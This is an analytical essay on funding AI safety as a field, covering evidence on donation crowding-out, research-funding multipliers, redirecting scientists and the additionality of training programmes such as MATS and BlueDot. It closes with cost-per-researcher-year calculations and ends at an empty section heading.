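De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that about two thirds of the estimates showed a negative relationship between the two. Donations fell by an average of 64 cents for each dollar of government support in experiments, but rose by an average of 6 cents in data from outside the laboratory. A more recent review, IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, finds little evidence of crowding out.

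In a typical experiment, participants divide a small sum between themselves and a shared fund. The experimenter then imposes a compulsory contribution to the fund and measures how much voluntary contributions fall. The 64-cent average is fairly precise (95% confidence interval 58 to 70 cents). But as de Wit and colleagues point out, the participants are few and know exactly what "the government" has contributed. Real donors know very little about the public funding of the charities they support, so they can hardly react to a change in it.

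Large AI safety funders are more like the laboratory subjects than like ordinary donors. There are about a dozen of them, they can look up many of each other's grants, and some take advice from the same people. A foundation officer considering a $2M grant to a safety group will ask what Coefficient Giving is planning, whereas someone giving $50 to a food bank doesn't check whether the city council has increased its grant. Crowding out is therefore probably stronger among these funders than the 6-cent average.

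### Federal money in American universities

Research funding is more like AI safety funding than food bank donations are, and estimates of its effect on other funders are mostly positive. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) uses a government survey of research spending at 266 American universities between 2010 and 2014. It divides each university into fields such as chemistry or economics, giving 3,460 units roughly the size of a department. It compares changes in federal funding with changes in funding from other sources, and uses earlier years' figures to reduce the influence of a department's own growth.

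A 1% rise in federal funding was associated with rises of 0.411% in funding from non-profits, 0.217% from state and local government and 0.468% from industry. Lanahan and colleagues explicitly don't claim causality. A department that hires a famous chemist may well get more money from all its funders at once. The results also fail a statistical test of the method's assumptions, though the researchers argue that the test is unreliable in this setting. About a third of the departments' yearly figures for non-profit and industry funding are zeros, which the researchers replaced with one dollar to take logarithms. On that scale, going from nothing to $50,000 counts for about 15 times as much as doubling an existing budget, so these estimates may depend heavily on departments that gained or lost an outside funder.

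The percentages sound impressive, but they need converting into dollars:

extra dollars per federal dollar = elasticity × (other source's money ÷ federal money).

For example, a life sciences field at a public university receives about $22M a year from the federal government and $2.4M from non-profits. A 1% rise in federal money, about $224,000, is associated with a 0.533% rise in non-profit money, or $12,800. That is less than 6 cents for each additional federal dollar. The other cases that Lanahan and colleagues describe are similar.

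| Field | Federal money | Other source | Elasticity | Extra per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, public universities | $22M | Non-profits, $2.4M | 0.533 | 6 cents |
| Life sciences, private universities | $43M | Non-profits, $5M | 0.700 | 8 cents |
| Engineering, biggest research budgets | $15M | State and local, $1.3M | 0.757 | 6 cents |
| Engineering, smaller budgets | $1.8M | Industry, $222,000 | 0.622 | 8 cents |
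| Social sciences, smaller budgets | $609,000 | Non-profits, $100,000 | 0.600 | 10 cents |

The returns are small because the federal government starts out so much larger than the other funders. The same elasticity gives very different returns when the starting sizes are different. Coefficient Giving gave about $409M to AI safety in 2025, and the other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157M between them. If their giving responded to Coefficient's with the elasticity that Lanahan and colleagues found for non-profits, Coefficient's M would be about 0.16. For a fund that gave $5M in the same year, while everyone else gave $561M, the same formula produces an M of 46. It is implausible that each dollar from a small fund brings in $46, so an elasticity estimated on a dominant funder shouldn't be applied to a minor one.

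The evidence is mixed for computer science, the discipline closest to technical AI safety. Lanahan and colleagues found no reliable effect of federal money on funding from any other source across all mathematics and computer science departments. Among the departments with the largest research budgets, they found the highest elasticities in the study, 1.06 for non-profit funding and 1.21 for industry funding. But they put a department in this group if its total research spending reached the top quarter in any of the five years, so departments could qualify because their outside funding had grown, which would exaggerate the effect.

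Estimates for medical and biological research are somewhat higher. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, a working paper, estimates that a dollar of federal money leads to 33 cents from other sources. The published version, *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2014), puts the figure at 26 cents for 1998 to 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The effect was larger at universities that had done less research before. This fits the signalling theory, since a company learns little from a federal grant to a university it already knows well, such as Harvard. But Heutel cites an earlier study by Payne that found crowding in at research universities and crowding out at teaching colleges.

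### When the first funder leaves

A cut in federal money could drive other funders away if that money had been attracting them, or bring them in if it had been holding them back. Blume-Kohout and colleagues found both responses after 2006, when NIH grants became harder to win. Universities with large research programmes kept their spending stable by using money from elsewhere. Total spending fell at universities with less research and no doctoral programmes, where outside funders had responded most strongly to federal money.

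The cuts and cancellations of American research grants since 2025 are a larger test. In *How the American Research University Survives*, Brown and Guile (2026) argue that the crisis has shown how heavily all research universities depend on federal money, and that the supposed diversity of the system gives them little protection. They don't estimate how much money other funders have supplied to replace the lost grants.

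Older figures suggest that other funders would find it very hard to fully replace a federal cut. Between 2010 and 2014, the federal government paid for 63% of academic research, while industry, non-profits, and state and local government each paid for 5 to 6%. To make up for a federal cut of one tenth, these three groups would have to increase their spending by more than a third. If the elasticities in the 2016 study were causal and applied to cuts as well as increases, the three groups would instead reduce their spending by 2 to 5%.

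### One scientist's gain

Early grants also seem to bring later funding to individual scientists, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt examined a Dutch programme that awards €250,000 grants to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. They compared applicants just above the cut-off with applicants just below it, whose proposals were about equally good. Over the next eight years, those above the cut-off received more than twice as much further funding as those below it, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant.

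The first grant doesn't seem to have made the winners better scientists, as measured by publications and citations, which were no higher than one would expect from their original scores. But the winners were more likely to apply for the programme's mid-career grant. Of the near-winners, 59% applied and 26% won one, compared with 40% and 10% of the near-losers. About 44% of the near-winners who applied were therefore successful, compared with 25% of the near-losers who applied. If the near-losers had applied as often as the near-winners and succeeded at their own rate, about 15% of them would have won. On this rough calculation, applying more often explains about a third of the gap, and a higher success rate among applicants explains the rest. The first grant may have impressed reviewers, or it may have given the winners more time to write a good proposal.

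Other studies found effects in the same direction but of different size and duration. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* summarises an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. In every country, early winners were more likely to win later grants, mainly because they applied more often and less because reviewers favoured them. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that in the full sample an early grant raised later research income but no other measure of output. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found a shorter-lived advantage among American medical researchers. Near-losers received $0.29M less from the NIH than near-winners in the first five years, but the difference was not significant in the next five.

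The ratio of the Dutch winners' €180,000 to the €250,000 grant, about 0.7, is not a multiplier. The later money came from two agencies, the Dutch research council and the European Research Council. The Dutch council had made the first grant, so its later grants don't count towards M. Both agencies also award their money through competitions, so unless the early grants persuaded them to enlarge their budgets, each extra euro for a winner was a euro less for another applicant.

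For a field-builder, it matters who the other applicant is. If two AI safety researchers compete for the same grant, the field gains nothing when an early award helps one beat the other. If an early award helps a safety researcher beat someone who works on computer graphics, AI safety gets more money from an outside funder and M is positive, even though total research funding hasn't changed. Whether society gains depends on what computer graphics has lost.

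### A philanthropist in a new field

A grant is a stronger signal to other funders when they know little about the recipient. Heutel found stronger crowding in for young charities, Blume-Kohout and colleagues for less established universities, and the lottery study for small charities. Many AI safety organisations are young, small and hard for outsiders to judge, so other donors could learn a lot from a respected funder's first grant to one of them, but would learn very little from a fifth grant to a well-known group.

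What other funders learn from a grant also depends on what they already know. A wealthy newcomer who can't read a machine learning paper may learn a lot from seeing that Coefficient has backed a laboratory. Another specialist grantmaker, who has already interviewed the staff, mostly learns that the laboratory now needs less money. Giving faster may also make each grant weaker evidence of quality, because a funder that triples its spending in a year probably has to accept proposals it would once have turned down.

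Most of this evidence is about how government funding affects private giving. A philanthropist who hopes that governments will take over a field needs to know how private giving affects government funding, and the results there are discouraging. In the published version of his paper, Heutel (2012) found no evidence that private donations raise or lower government grants. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies of American higher education in which private gifts reduced government support, apparently because politicians could spend the money on something more popular. Neither case is much like AI safety, where governments had almost no budget to cut when the first private donors arrived.

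Funders have the most control over whether their grantees keep asking others for money. AI safety groups spend time writing proposals and meeting donors, and a group that already has two years' funding has less reason to do either. A funder could pay for only part of a budget, or pay for a new project and leave the old ones to others, as the lottery grants usually did. This would probably raise the multiplier, but researchers would lose some of their grant-funded time to fundraising, and a group that failed to find the rest of its budget might have to close.

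## Does funding draw researchers into a new topic, and do they stay?

Targeted money draws scientists into a topic, but mostly those who were already working close to it. The best evidence comes from American medical research and tracks these scientists for only about five years. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI safety, so funders in that field have to judge how far the findings apply.

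### Paying scientists to change direction

Most grants from the NIH, the American medical research funder, go to projects that scientists think up themselves. The agency also issues targeted calls for proposals, typically setting aside $2–3M per call for a fairly narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. It issues some calls because Congress requests them and others to fill gaps where it has no active grants. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used such calls partly to open up neglected fields.

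The economist Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. He first needed to know how far each scientist would have to move to answer each call. For this he used an algorithm that compares the text of two documents, here the call and the scientist's past publications:

similarity of a and b = Σ (weight of topic j in a) × (weight of topic j in b).

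A topic's weight rises with how often a document mentions it and falls with the square root of how common it is in the literature. Sharing a topic with a frequency of one in 10,000 therefore adds 100 times as much to two documents' similarity as sharing one with a frequency of one in 100, if they mention both topics equally often.

Myers then studied who applied, using about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls. The average scientist had roughly a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. Both money and similarity raised that chance, but similarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

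To put money and similarity on one scale, he estimated an equation of the form

chance of applying = constant + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals.

The ratio σ/φ is the extra money a scientist would need to be as likely to answer a call one unit less similar to her past work. The last term, the number of rivals she would expect, is included because a large pot attracts competitors, who deter other applicants and so make money look less attractive than it is. To estimate the number of rivals each scientist would expect, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying without that term and added up the predictions for everyone else. He then estimated the equation again with the term included. In the checks in Myers's online appendix, one standard deviation of similarity is worth five to nine standard deviations of money without the correction for rivals, and three to six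 with it.

A scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her earlier work. That is a small change of direction. If she has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

Other figures from the same research fit this estimate. In lecture slides, Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money buys a 1% change of direction. At that rate a 30% change takes 300% more money, which is again four times the original amount. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, puts the sum for a 30% change at about $4M. That is an expected sum, so if half of the applicants win, each winner would have to receive about $8M. (Another figure in circulation,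 an extra $1M a year, comes from an earlier draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract says only that the sum is substantial.)

The estimate could be too high, because the NIH didn't set the size of its calls at random. If it offered more money for topics scientists disliked, money would seem less persuasive than it is.

The estimate is also for shifting a typical scientist, and funders can often avoid that expense by finding scientists whose work is already close to the topic. The NIH had about 140,000 potential applicants, and a typical targeted competition drew only about 25 applications, so a call can fill all its places without anyone changing topic very much. If a funder of AI safety issues a call on the reliability of neural networks, many of the applicants will probably already study that subject. The money may help them do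 more, but counting them all as new safety researchers would exaggerate the talent multiplier.

Switching topics may also be easier in AI safety than in medicine. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning researcher who moves into safety can mostly keep the same computers and software. She still has to learn a new literature and find new collaborators, which may be just as hard for her as for a biologist.

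### Winners, losers and the fifth year

Scientists who win a targeted grant might have worked on its topic anyway, so Myers compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. NIH review panels cover types of science, while the institutes that pay for the grants mostly cover diseases and have separate budgets. One of two equally good proposals can therefore win because it went to an institute with more money. If the institute's budget is unrelated to the scientists' own plans, later differences between winners and losers come from the grant. The comparison covered 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 ordinary applications.

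Applicants who won grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Targeted grants also produced at least as many publications as ordinary ones. Myers concludes that this may more than make up for the cost of getting scientists to change direction.

It is less clear how long the change lasts. In 2019 Myers wrote that both effects were temporary and faded after four to five years. ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a press summary of a draft, reports that many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended. But in his 2024 slides Myers says the redirections persist.

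The difference may be one of wording, since a shift that lasts four years and weakens in the fifth could reasonably be called either persistent or temporary. The average award paid about $400,000 in its first year and $1.9M in total, which suggests that it ran for nearly five years, so the shift seems to have lasted about as long as the money. His charts stop five years after the decision, so they don't show what these scientists worked on after that.

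If the gap between winners and losers does close, it may be because the losers caught up, not because the winners left the topic. Losers could revise a failed proposal and resubmit it as an ordinary application, and some presumably got their money a year or two later. In that case, the targeted grant made the work happen sooner, but both groups ended up on the topic.

### What happens to the work

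Researchers who move far from their earlier work tend to produce work with less impact. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each new paper or patent was from its author's earlier work and compared that distance with the new work's later influence. The data cover 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). The further researchers moved, the harder their papers were to publish, the fewer citations those papers received and the less likely the papers were to be among the most cited 5%. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields and career stages, and under different funding arrangements.

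The COVID-19 pandemic was a large natural test of what happens when researchers change topic, because so many did so at once. Papers on COVID-19 generally had more impact than others because demand for information was high. But among those papers, too, impact fell steeply as authors moved further from their previous research.

A move that lowers a researcher's citations can still be worthwhile from a field-builder's point of view. Suppose her work on a new topic is 40% less good than her usual work, but the topic matters twice as much. Her output is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it was before. Citations don't measure the difference in importance, and they may also undervalue the first papers in a new field, because hardly anyone is there to cite them. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee similarly objects that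 the study neglects the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. Researchers also choose whether to move, and some may do so because their old work was going badly.

Even so, a funder who only counts how many researchers join a field will probably overestimate what the field gains from those who come from distant subjects. This matters for AI safety, which recruits from subjects such as physics and mathematics as well as from machine learning.

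### When the money goes into pay

If few researchers are able or willing to join a field, new money mostly raises the pay of those already in it. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found this pattern in American wage data. Government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to the commentary *Rerouting the pork barrel*, mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise.

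New funding can raise salaries more than it adds researchers. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who cost $150,000 each a year, or $15M in total, and a funder adds $3M a year. At the old salary, this would pay for 20 more researchers. But if a 1% rise in pay attracts only 0.5% more people, pay rises by about 13% and the number of researchers by about 6%. The field then gains six researchers instead of 20, and nearly two thirds of the new money goes to the 100 who were already there.

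Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high because the spending raises researchers' wages. Employers without government funding must also pay these higher wages, so they do less research. A similar effect in a philanthropic field would lower the talent multiplier, since some researchers at a newly funded organisation would have come from another group doing similar work.

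AI safety funders can hardly raise pay across machine learning, because companies spend vastly more. But few people have the experience to lead a safety team, and two new organisations that want to hire the same person will bid up her salary. The shortage should ease as junior researchers gain experience, though that takes years. A funder that triples its grants in one year, as Coefficient Giving nearly did in 2026, should therefore expect more of the money to go into higher salaries than if it had increased its grants gradually.

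### Growth by contact

Researchers can also enter a field because someone in it recruited them, rather than in response to a funder's offer, and then the field's growth depends on its present size. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, described this process with equations borrowed from the study of epidemics. In their models, people take up a topic through contact with those who work on it, usually go through an apprenticeship, and later leave. The models fitted the growth in the number of authors in several fields, including carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

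Leaving out the apprenticeship, the equation is

dn/dt = b × n × (1 − n/P) − n/T.

Here n is the number of people in the field and P is the number who could ever join, including those who have. Each member recruits b people a year while nearly everyone is still outside, and stays for T years on average. The part before the minus sign counts arrivals, which slow down as the pool empties, and the part after it counts departures. While the field is small, each member recruits about

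k = b × T

people before leaving. If k is above 1, members more than replace themselves and the field grows. If it is below 1, the field shrinks.

Suppose a field has 100 members and 10,000 potential recruits. Members stay for five years on average, so about 20 leave each year. Each member recruits an average of 0.18 people a year, so about 18 join. A funder could pay for summer schools and supervision that raise the recruitment rate to 0.30, or for longer contracts that double the average stay.

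| | Recruits per member per year | Average stay | k | Size after 10 years | Eventual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No funding | 0.18 | 5 years | 0.9 | 81 | 0 |
| More recruitment | 0.30 | 5 years | 1.5 | 259 | 3,333 |
| Longer stays | 0.18 | 10 years | 1.8 | 217 | 4,444 |

After ten years the recruitment programme looks better. But longer stays lead to a larger field in the end, because k is higher.

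These results assume that the funding continues. If the recruitment programme closes after five years and recruitment falls back to 0.18, the field peaks at about 162 members and then shrinks, returning to 100 after another 22 years or so. The model has no critical mass of the kind field-builders often hope for, at which a young field becomes self-sustaining, because whether a small field grows depends on k, which does not depend on n. A temporary grant can have a permanent effect only if it permanently changes how well people recruit, how long they stay or how many could join, for example by setting up a degree course that a university then keeps running.

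When k is already above 1, extra people mostly speed up the field's growth. In the field with k of 1.5, a grant that adds 20 members at the start puts the field slightly less than two years ahead, but it still levels off at 3,333 members.

It is difficult to measure k for a real field because early growth depends on the difference between b and 1/T. A field that recruits quickly and loses people quickly can therefore grow at the same rate as one that recruits slowly and keeps them. If contact accounted for all of AI safety's recent growth of about 40% a year, each member recruited about 0.54 people a year assuming an average stay of five years, or 0.39 assuming 20 years. A good fit also doesn't show that contact caused the growth, since outside events can produce much the same curve.

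### Students and new posts

Because long stays matter so much in this model, field-builders have good reason to prefer students to established scientists. Someone who stays for 20 years has to recruit only one person in that time to replace herself, while someone who leaves when a four- or five-year grant ends has to recruit one before then.

There is fairly strong evidence, at least in medicine, that it takes a lot of money to move established scientists to a new topic. Myers had a very large sample, and the importance of past work appears in both the raw figures and his model. The evidence that they leave again is much weaker, because his own accounts differ and the charts stop early.

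The argument for students is mostly inferred from the same findings. A student has little past work to abandon, so she should find it easier to choose a new topic. Once she has trained in it, the difficulty of switching that keeps established scientists in their fields should help keep her in this one. Myers's data provide little direct evidence on this, because they mostly cover established researchers. In his comparison of winners and losers, applicants to targeted calls had won their first standard NIH grant seven or eight years earlier on average. Only about 20% were new investigators, compared with 26% of ordinary applicants, so such calls may be a poor way to reach newcomers.

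The most relevant comparison between career stages concerns productivity. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) examines applications to the NIH between 1980 and 2000. Postdoctoral fellowships and standard research grants each led to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of about 20% for the fellows and 7% for the grant winners. Because a fellowship costs much less than a standard grant, the extra paper cost far less when it came from a junior researcher. But Jacob and Lefgren counted publications, and a fellow can publish more without changing topic or staying in research. AI safety fellowships report where their alumni work, but those reports don't show where the alumni would have worked without the fellowship.

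A new permanent post should last longer than a grant, because the university keeps paying the salary. But the professor who holds it is usually free to change topic, and once the original funding ends she may move to another field to pursue the next large funding call. The post keeps a researcher in the field only if she still finds the subject worth studying, or if the university replaces her with someone who does.

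New students also need supervisors, and in a young field these often have to be established scientists from other fields. This could justify funding such scientists to switch topics, even if the move is expensive and temporary. Suppose a professor works on AI safety for five years, then returns to her old subject. If she trains two students in that time who each stay for 20 years, the field gains 45 researcher-years, 40 of them from her students.

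## How many people do AI safety training programmes add to the field?

Hundreds of alumni of AI safety training programmes now work in the field, but it is much less clear how many would have entered it anyway. The programmes publish figures on where their alumni work, but none of the large ones seem to have published what happened to similar applicants they rejected. Estimates of how many people the programmes added therefore rely heavily on alumni's own accounts and on guesswork.

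### What people in the field credit

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. They included staff of AI companies, technical and policy organisations and the training programmes themselves, and promising people early in their careers. The team mainly wanted to evaluate its own grants. One open-ended question asked for the four most important influences on their career, which could be anything, including "my partner".

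Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60% of respondents in 2023 listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher | 37 | 11% |
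| The writing of Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy itself | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

People can sincerely credit an influence even if they would have chosen the same career without it. Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, described many influences to Bergal. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14, went to a summer programme at 17, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, had a call with 80,000 Hours and did three internships. He also came close to joining a trading firm. The call introduced him to people in the field, including some he already knew but had been too nervous to approach. Without it, a Cambridge friend might have given him the same push, or he might have become a trader. Several funders could each claim credit for his career, so adding up their claims would count him several times.

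Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, says a career grant and a fellowship were very important to him, but he thinks he would probably have entered AI governance without them, only more slowly. In a survey like this one, his answer would count the same as that of someone who would not otherwise have entered the field.

Surveying only people who ended up in the field is a further problem. At a hypothetical university, 200 students join an AI safety group and 10 of them enter the field, as do 10 of the 10,000 students who never joined. In a survey of those 20 people, half will name the group. The result would be the same if the group had changed nobody's mind and had only brought together ten students who were already keen. The survey would also miss the 190 members who went elsewhere, including any whom the group put off.

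Bergal acknowledges most of this. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose influence it was measuring, and respondents may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. She says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data. The answers also mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started, so they are a poor guide to today's programmes. The survey is reasonable evidence that university groups and 80,000 Hours reached many of the people who now work in the field, but it can't show how many of those people joined because of them.

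### What the programmes report

MATS runs a twelve-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. For its summer 2026 cohort, it had about 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers (MATS, 2026). It has now supported more than 630 researchers. Earlier in 2026, MATS reported that 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups and that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. On its website, MATS now puts this share at 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026. The share could be lower because recent fellows are still looking for jobs, or because some earlier ones have left the field.

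Training one MATS fellow may well cost around $100,000 in total. The stipend is $19,200, and the website lists another $24,000 for computing, though fellows on technical tracks can get up to $16,000 of computing a month, or $48,000 in all. Stipend and computing therefore come to roughly $43,000 to $67,000, before housing, meals, travel and staff. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists two payments from Coefficient in 2025 that total about $15.5M. If that money covered two cohorts of 120, Coefficient alone paid about $64,000 per fellow.

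BlueDot's introductory courses cost far less. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot received 450 applications for that year's course and made 342 offers, and the course cost about £440 per student. Of the 342 people offered places, 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted. That number had risen to 123 by 2024, based on an alumni survey and a search of online profiles.

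BlueDot then reviewed the original applications of the 105 newcomers. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes most of those would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter it, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The 20 are about 16% of the 123, a little above the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot as a whole. This is a sensible way to split the total, though BlueDot's effect on both groups is uncertain. Some of the 20 might have discovered AI safety after ChatGPT brought it into the news, and some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans.

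BlueDot's current claims are harder to reconcile with the size of the field. BlueDot advertises more than 10,000 alumni on its website and says 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months. If that rate applied to all 10,000, about 2,500 would have found such roles. But an October 2026 interview on BlueDot's blog puts the number of people working full time on making AI go well at only 2,000 to 3,000. The 25% figure probably covers only recent graduates, or includes many jobs outside AI safety.

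Other programmes seem to have similar results. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, gives a preliminary estimate that around 80% of alumni are still in AI safety. More than 10% of the fellows later did another fellowship, so adding up the programmes' totals would count some people twice. The totals also depend on who is counted as working in the field. One person in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time.

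The natural comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place. BlueDot made no offer to 108 people in 2022, and MATS put about 63 on a waiting list in 2026, but neither seems to have followed them up. Some were probably about as good as those who got in. When MATS compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings, the applications explained only about a quarter of the variation at best. A coding test helped to predict who was admitted but not how well they did. (These comparisons cover only people who got in, so applications may still separate the best of the 2,200 from the worst.)

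Rejection doesn't necessarily keep people out of the field. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. A follow-up of rejected applicants would have to account for those who later got into MATS or another programme.

For now, the closest substitute is to ask participants what they would have done otherwise. In the winter of 2023–24, 24% of the 63 MATS scholars said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else, though they could choose more than one answer. Participants in TARA, a course with weekly Saturday sessions, put their chance of finishing its technical curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, according to *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*. Only 19 people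 answered, and people who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate how well they could do without it.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to estimate how much research a programme's participants would eventually produce for a given budget. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* sets out the method, and a companion piece applies it to events for professionals. Many of the inputs are now out of date, but the method shows which assumptions such an estimate needs.

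The unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model scales other work up or down. A professor's year counts as ten, for example, and an engineer's or PhD student's as a tenth. For each participant,

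research years = type × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

where the integral runs over 60 years.

In the Center's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start work in two years and continue for 58. The example assumes that they would all work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something of no value to safety without it. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 research years per $1M.

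The full model replaces the 2% with a chain of probabilities. A student has to pursue safety seriously, for instance by finding a research internship, then get into a leading PhD programme, and then find a job at a strong research institution. Some students skip the PhD. Each step has one probability with the programme and another without it. The model then adjusts for ability and the relevance of the research, and finally for productivity, people leaving AI, and delay. For undergraduate research stipends, these final adjustments cut the estimate from 18,000 research years per $1M to 340, partly because a year of research eight years from now counts for about 0.17 of one today.

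The table converts the Center's results into dollars per research year and includes two cases in which a funder simply pays a very able researcher.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9M | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |
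| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Prize competition for professionals | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |

By this estimate, a $5,200 social event produces nearly twice as much research as a top scientist does in a year. The estimate is this high because the Center assumes that the event makes every guest's research slightly more relevant for years afterwards, and many guests are professors. One reader calculated that the assumed increase was about 25%, and found it surprising that a single social could add half a research year per guest. The reader also noticed that the Center divided by 400 guests, although its other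 inputs implied about 312.

Other readers asked how one year of a scientist's work could count as 84. The Center had assumed that she was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before discounting. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one. Another asked which inputs came from feedback surveys and which from the Center's own opinions.

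The Center acknowledges that most of the inputs were guesses. It describes them as second-hand figures that followed "a short moment of thought", which its staff then adjusted. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to discuss the inputs for their programme. The Center also says that choosing between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a result by a factor of a thousand. A funder could reasonably use the model to see why a $9M programme for teenagers needs a very large effect to justify its cost, but the dollar figures are too uncertain to guide a budget.

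### The cost of an added researcher-year

A simpler calculation, without weights for ability or relevance, makes the main uncertainty easier to see. Suppose a fellowship costs C per fellow and a share p of fellows go on to work in the field. Of those, a share a would have entered anyway, and the fellowship brings them in d years sooner. The rest are additions who stay for T years. Then

cost per added researcher-year = C / (p × [(1 − a) × T + a × d]).

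A hypothetical programme trains 100 fellows at $100,000 each, and 75 of them enter the field, the same share as at MATS. We assume that those who would not have entered without the programme stay for five years, and that the rest of the 75 would have entered anyway, half a year later.

| Share who would have entered anyway | People added | Researcher-years added | Cost per added researcher-year |
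|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 308 | $33,000 |
| 40% | 45 | 240 | $42,000 |
| 60% | 30 | 173 | $58,000 |
| 80% | 15 | 105 | $95,000 |

The cost of an added year nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, even though the fellowship could report the same 75% success rate in every row. BlueDot's figures suggest that the lower rows are more realistic, since 85 of its 105 newcomers already wanted to enter the field. Those rows may be too pessimistic for a fellowship that gives people money, a mentor and three months to do research, because many people who want to enter a field never manage it.

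How long people stay in the field matters about as much. One commenter on Bergal's post expects AI systems to outpace perhaps half of new entrants at research before those entrants can catch up. If that left each person added to the field with only two useful years, the cost in the 40% row would rise from $42,000 to $95,000. In reply to a similar worry, Bergal says that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, so programmes still look worthwhile even if time is very short. She makes an exception for work with much younger people, such as high school students.

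Cheap courses look very good on this measure. If BlueDot's 20 additions stay for five years and the other 85 arrived half a year early, the 2022 course added about 143 researcher-years at roughly £1,060 each. But some of its alumni presumably also needed an expensive fellowship before they could get a job, and the £440 doesn't include that, so the cost of the whole route into the field would be a fairer figure.

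None of these figures includes a salary. Suppose a year of research costs an employer $150,000. In the 60% row, a funder who trains fellows and then pays their salaries spends about $208,000 per added year. If a technology company pays the salaries instead, the funder spends $58,000 and the company's $150,000 counts as later funding, so the funding multiplier M is about 2.6. This assumes the company wouldn't have hired another safety researcher in the fellow's place.

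### When one trainee takes another's job

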